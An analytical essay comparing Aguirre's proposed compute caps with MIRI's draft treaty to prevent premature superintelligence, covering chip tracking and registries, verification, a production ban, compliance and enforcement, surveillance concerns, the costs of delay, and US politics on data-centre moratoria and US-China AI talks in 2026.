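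In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes two numerical caps on compute. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He would limit the total compute behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest training runs of 2025, and the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. In his example, the American government first asks companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap, and within about a year requires them to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. It then negotiates with China and others to create an international agency, which could lower the cap as algorithms improve or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

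Under Aguirre's proposal, the count of operations for a distilled model also includes those that went into the larger model it learned from, so a company could not get under the cap by training a small model on a large one's output. Discarded trial models do not count towards the final model's total, so researchers could run as many experiments as they had chips for.

However, Aguirre does not expect these caps to prevent AGI, because he thinks a compute limit would probably have to be quite low to stop AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a system running at the speed cap could contain 100,000 minds as fast as a human brain. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. To discourage AGI itself, he would require licences for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and make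 their developers strictly liable for any harm the systems cause.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a much lower cap. It includes the full text of a draft treaty that aims to stop progress before AGI can automate AI research. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025 and slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but ban further training of them above 10^23 FLOP.

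| | Yudkowsky | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run allowed | No figure; falls over time | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Speed limit on running AI | None; large clusters shut down | 10^20 FLOP/s | None fixed; inspectors may impose one |
| Hardware under special supervision | All graphics chips sold | Clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
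| Duration | Indefinite | Until an international agency lifts the cap | Unlimited, with a review every three years |

The two numerical caps on training differ by a factor of 1,000, a difference that better algorithms could make up within about three to six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

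### Why ordinary computers mostly escape

The designs target the large clusters that train leading models because these are much easier to find than single chips. AI accelerators also differ visibly from other chips, with large stacks of high-bandwidth memory and circuits built to multiply matrices, so inspectors can largely ignore phones and laptops. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists spend. The MIRI team calculates that sixteen would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

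On a strict reading, the exemption would not cover some large gaming centres. The draft treaty also limits an unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes and covers hardware that people could repurpose for AI, so 54 RTX 4090 gaming cards (24 gigabytes each) in one building would have to be registered. A large gaming centre could easily have that many.

Dath ilan apparently held back all its computers, so nobody there had to separate dangerous chips from harmless ones or monitor how people used them. An exemption for ordinary computers works only while they are too weak to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to change that eventually. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for proposing to restrict research instead.

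The draft treaty's research restrictions would include the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. Of everything in the three designs, this comes closest to dath ilan. Because phone and AI chips are made in the same factories, a halt to manufacturing research would gradually slow the improvement of ordinary computers too. The draft combines all four ways of holding back hardware: it would slow the improvement of chips, let the treaty's governing council cap yearly output, deny AI chips to countries that do not join, and control how members use their AI chips.

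### From the factory to the running chip

Inspectors would start at the factory, because chips are easiest to count before they are sold. Under the MIRI draft, they would track each AI chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The closest precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor former missile plants for 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles leaving them. Chips are easier to hide than missiles, but Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most AI processors. They say China's growing domestic supply chain is a complication.

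The next step is a registry of existing chips. Each government would list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before chips moved. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could write off chips and later repair them.

Existing chips matter because even a small share of them is enough for a banned training run. If governments failed to find 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and one owner had all the missing chips in one place, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments look for the largest clusters first.

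| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Planned date of registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, inspectors would reach each size of cluster at about the time a cluster that size could complete a banned run. But the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to register all clusters, which looks unrealistic for the smallest ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can see its building, power lines and waste heat. The team is unsure whether states could reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For these, inspectors would depend on sales records, informers and police work, and past smuggling into China suggests that they would miss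 some.

Inspectors would then need regular access to the registered sites. Owners could keep their chips, but small clusters would have to move into larger buildings, where the owners could still use them remotely. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would first check its code against a list of permitted techniques. Resident inspectors are normal in some industries, and the United States keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. Military data centres would be harder to include, and the draft replaces some physical access there with automatic monitoring.

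Finally, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Training a large model needs faster connections between chips than serving customers does, so a data centre with slow cables can't easily be used for training. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check the result. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

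Aguirre would have the chips do much of this work. Many phones already contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity and refuse unapproved software. Similar features could restrict an AI chip to connecting with chips on an approved list, or disable it when its licence expired. They could also help prove its location. If a chip signs and returns a message within a thousandth of a second, it cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

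Aguirre thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, because a state could probably bypass the security features of today's chips, and owners could refuse to install an update. They estimate that mechanisms able to resist a state would take another two to five years to develop. Aguirre also expects a robust system to need new generations of chips, so the two views are closer than they seem. A treaty signed soon would still have to rely mainly on inspectors visiting sites.

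Two weaknesses would remain even with good inspectors. Developers might be able to spread a training run over many small sites, each below the limit. The draft restricts research into such training, but nobody knows how well that would work. Inspectors would also find it much harder to detect a finished model helping with forbidden research than to detect the training of a new one. The MIRI team wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. By late 2026, AI companies were using their models heavily for research, so a treaty would probably need stricter controls on running models than the draft provides.

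### If the world stopped making AI chips

Scher and colleagues mention a ban on producing AI chips as a fallback if inspectors could not track new ones. Such a ban would stop chips from accumulating, as they would if only their use were limited. How quickly the existing stock shrank would depend on how long chips last.

Suppose the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents when production stops and that output had been doubling every year. Suppose also that every chip works for exactly *L* years. After *t* years, the share of the stock still working is

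(1 − 2^−(*L* − *t*)) / (1 − 2^−*L*)

| Years after production stops | Millions left if chips last 4 years | Millions left if chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The stock of AI chips shrinks slowly at first because it grew so fast that most of the chips are nearly new. If chips last four years, more than half of the world's AI computing power remains after three. A 100-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP needs 60,000 H100s, only 0.3 percent of the original stock, so developers could keep doing runs of that size until almost all the chips had failed. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, effective compute after three years would be 14 times its starting level with four-year chips and 26 times with eight-year chips.

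The ban would still leave a much smaller stock than continued growth, which would take it to 160 million in three years. But the ban would only limit expansion. To remove hardware that developers already have, governments would need to confiscate it, switch it off or wait for it to wear out.

If a ban stopped the production of new AI chips, existing ones might take longer than four years to wear out. Owners often retire chips after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Without newer ones, they would have good reason to repair old chips and run them gently. Chips also fail at different ages, so some would keep working long after the average one had failed.

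### Whether countries and companies would comply

A company that broke the limit could earn enormous sums by automating work, and a country could gain weapons and intelligence that its rivals lacked. Aguirre thinks this temptation is mistaken because AGI would take power away from the people who built it, so cheating would gain them nothing. Compliance would be much easier if governments came to believe this. But a government that expects to stay in control of its AI still has a strong reason to cheat, and the draft treaty has to deal with such governments too.

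The proposed treaty relies on detecting violations early and threatening violators. Members could respond first with sanctions, then by sabotaging or seizing chips, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. They would agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

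Arms control treaties have a mixed record. Most countries have kept to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Because the United States and China have nuclear weapons, threats of force are also least credible against the two countries that matter most. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Few governments are likely to agree unless they share his view of AI.

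Leaving countries out of the limits would shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

### Who would hold the power

The draft gives the United States and China control of the treaty's executive council, although they could admit others. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that sets the thresholds. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Many countries would probably see this as two powers dividing control of a technology between themselves.

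Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power far more than limits would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply for people who expect superintelligence soon. For those who think it is distant or impossible, the limits would concentrate power now to prevent a concentration that might never happen.

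The agreement might also remain in force after researchers had solved the safety problem. The council can relax the rules only by consensus, so either country could block a change, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow. The team regards the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure, and it may well have both effects.

### Surveillance and the freedom to compute

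The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow made a broader argument against restricting computers in a 2011 talk, "The Coming War on General Computation". He was mainly discussing copyright, but he expected other industries to demand similar restrictions. He argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, so companies instead sell a complete computer with hidden software that monitors its owner and overrides their instructions. Once such software exists, governments and criminals can use it too.

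Aguirre's chips would fit that description. He points out that Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely, but that lock protects the owner, whereas a remote licence could stop owners from using their own chips for something forbidden. His argument that few people own such chips is stronger. The checks would apply to significant clusters, report only how much computing took place and run on software that anyone could inspect. He concedes that people will still object on privacy grounds and that the scheme resembles nationalizing computing power, but he would prefer it to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself.

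This largely answers Doctorow as long as the limit applies only to large clusters, but it would no longer do so if better algorithms forced governments to lower the threshold until it covered home computers. The MIRI draft tries to prevent that by restricting research, which moves much of the burden from owners of machines to researchers. Governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence on them, encourage colleagues to report them, and ban teaching or publishing prohibited methods. The team cites American secrecy law on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but notes that it is unsettled whether that law is constitutional when it covers ideas developed outside government.

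### What people would give up

AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and a limit would postpone those benefits. Aguirre thinks people could get most of them from narrower AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. The draft treaty provides for such uses, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and can allow larger training runs for them. Existing chatbots would also stay available.

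Aguirre admits that some cures will take longer without AGI, and he considers this a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still the better choice because almost everyone can enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. But about 60 million people die each year, and those who die during the delay would miss the benefits.

In a rough calculation that very generously assumes AGI would immediately prevent every death, about 0.75 percent of the people alive today would die for each year of delay. If only those people are counted, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 30-year delay would have to lower that chance by about 22 points, or by about 2 points if AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Counting future generations would make a delay easier to justify. The result therefore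 depends mostly on how dangerous AGI is and whether people would use the time well, and informed estimates of both differ enormously.

### Politics at the end of 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments did not yet have the will for such an agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared that year. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. None of these steps itself limits hardware, although companies that wanted to agree on a pace might find compute the easiest thing to measure.

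Local anger about data centres has led to a more direct proposal to limit hardware. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* reports that 71 percent of Americans oppose building them, and describes complaints about electricity bills, pollution, noise and water. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would freeze data centre construction and expansion nationwide until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI.

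Data centres helped shape the November 2026 midterm elections, when voters approved dozens of local measures against them, according to *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* (UA.News). Two weeks later, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup*, Times Republican, 2026). President Trump promotes data centres, so a national freeze is unlikely to become law while he is in office.

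Some states have already moved to limit data centres. New York's governor announced a one-year moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. In Texas, the governor paused grid approvals in August for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and his elected successor has promised a formal moratorium. At 700 watts per chip, 75 megawatts would power about 100,000 H100s, or perhaps half that number after allowing for cooling and other equipment. A site just below the Texas limit could therefore still run enough chips for a very large training run.

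Apart from export controls, these moratoria are the only measures in American politics that would clearly limit hardware, though only indirectly. They would restrict buildings and electricity in one country, but factories could keep making chips. Companies could build abroad, or put newer chips into existing buildings unless the law counted that as expansion.

People who want to delay AGI disagree about how much time even a complete stop to compute growth would gain. Some argue that compute growth directly supplies about half of AI progress and that about half of algorithmic progress also depends on it, so stopping it would cut progress to a quarter of its previous speed. One run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model shows a similar slowdown. In that run, if compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI that can take over an AI company's programming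 would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stopped two years later, the delay would be only about one year, because developers would already have most of the compute they needed.

Sceptics think the chips already installed are enough for superhuman AI and that better algorithms will eventually let developers use far fewer. One sceptic guesses that even ending chip production worldwide would multiply the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3, a delay of about one to six years if three years remained. The two sides' ranges are not very far apart, and both depend on compute ceasing to grow everywhere, so an American moratorium alone would bring a shorter delay.

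Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, argues that an American moratorium on new data centres would mainly help China. He reports that 78 percent of the AI compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, and that China can complete a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, compared with about two years in America. These figures suggest that a moratorium would affect most of the world's growth in compute, at least until companies found sites elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that China would overtake the United States, because Lacalle also says that China is short of advanced chips rather than buildings. A moratorium would help China much more if the American government also let Nvidia sell China the chips that American companies had no room for.

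The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about hardware. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

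These steps resemble the early stages of the path sketched by Scher and colleagues. The two countries would first open secure channels and share information about their most dangerous systems, then tell each other about large training runs and where their data centres are. They would negotiate a training cap and a chip registry only after that, and neither government has proposed a cap or a registry.
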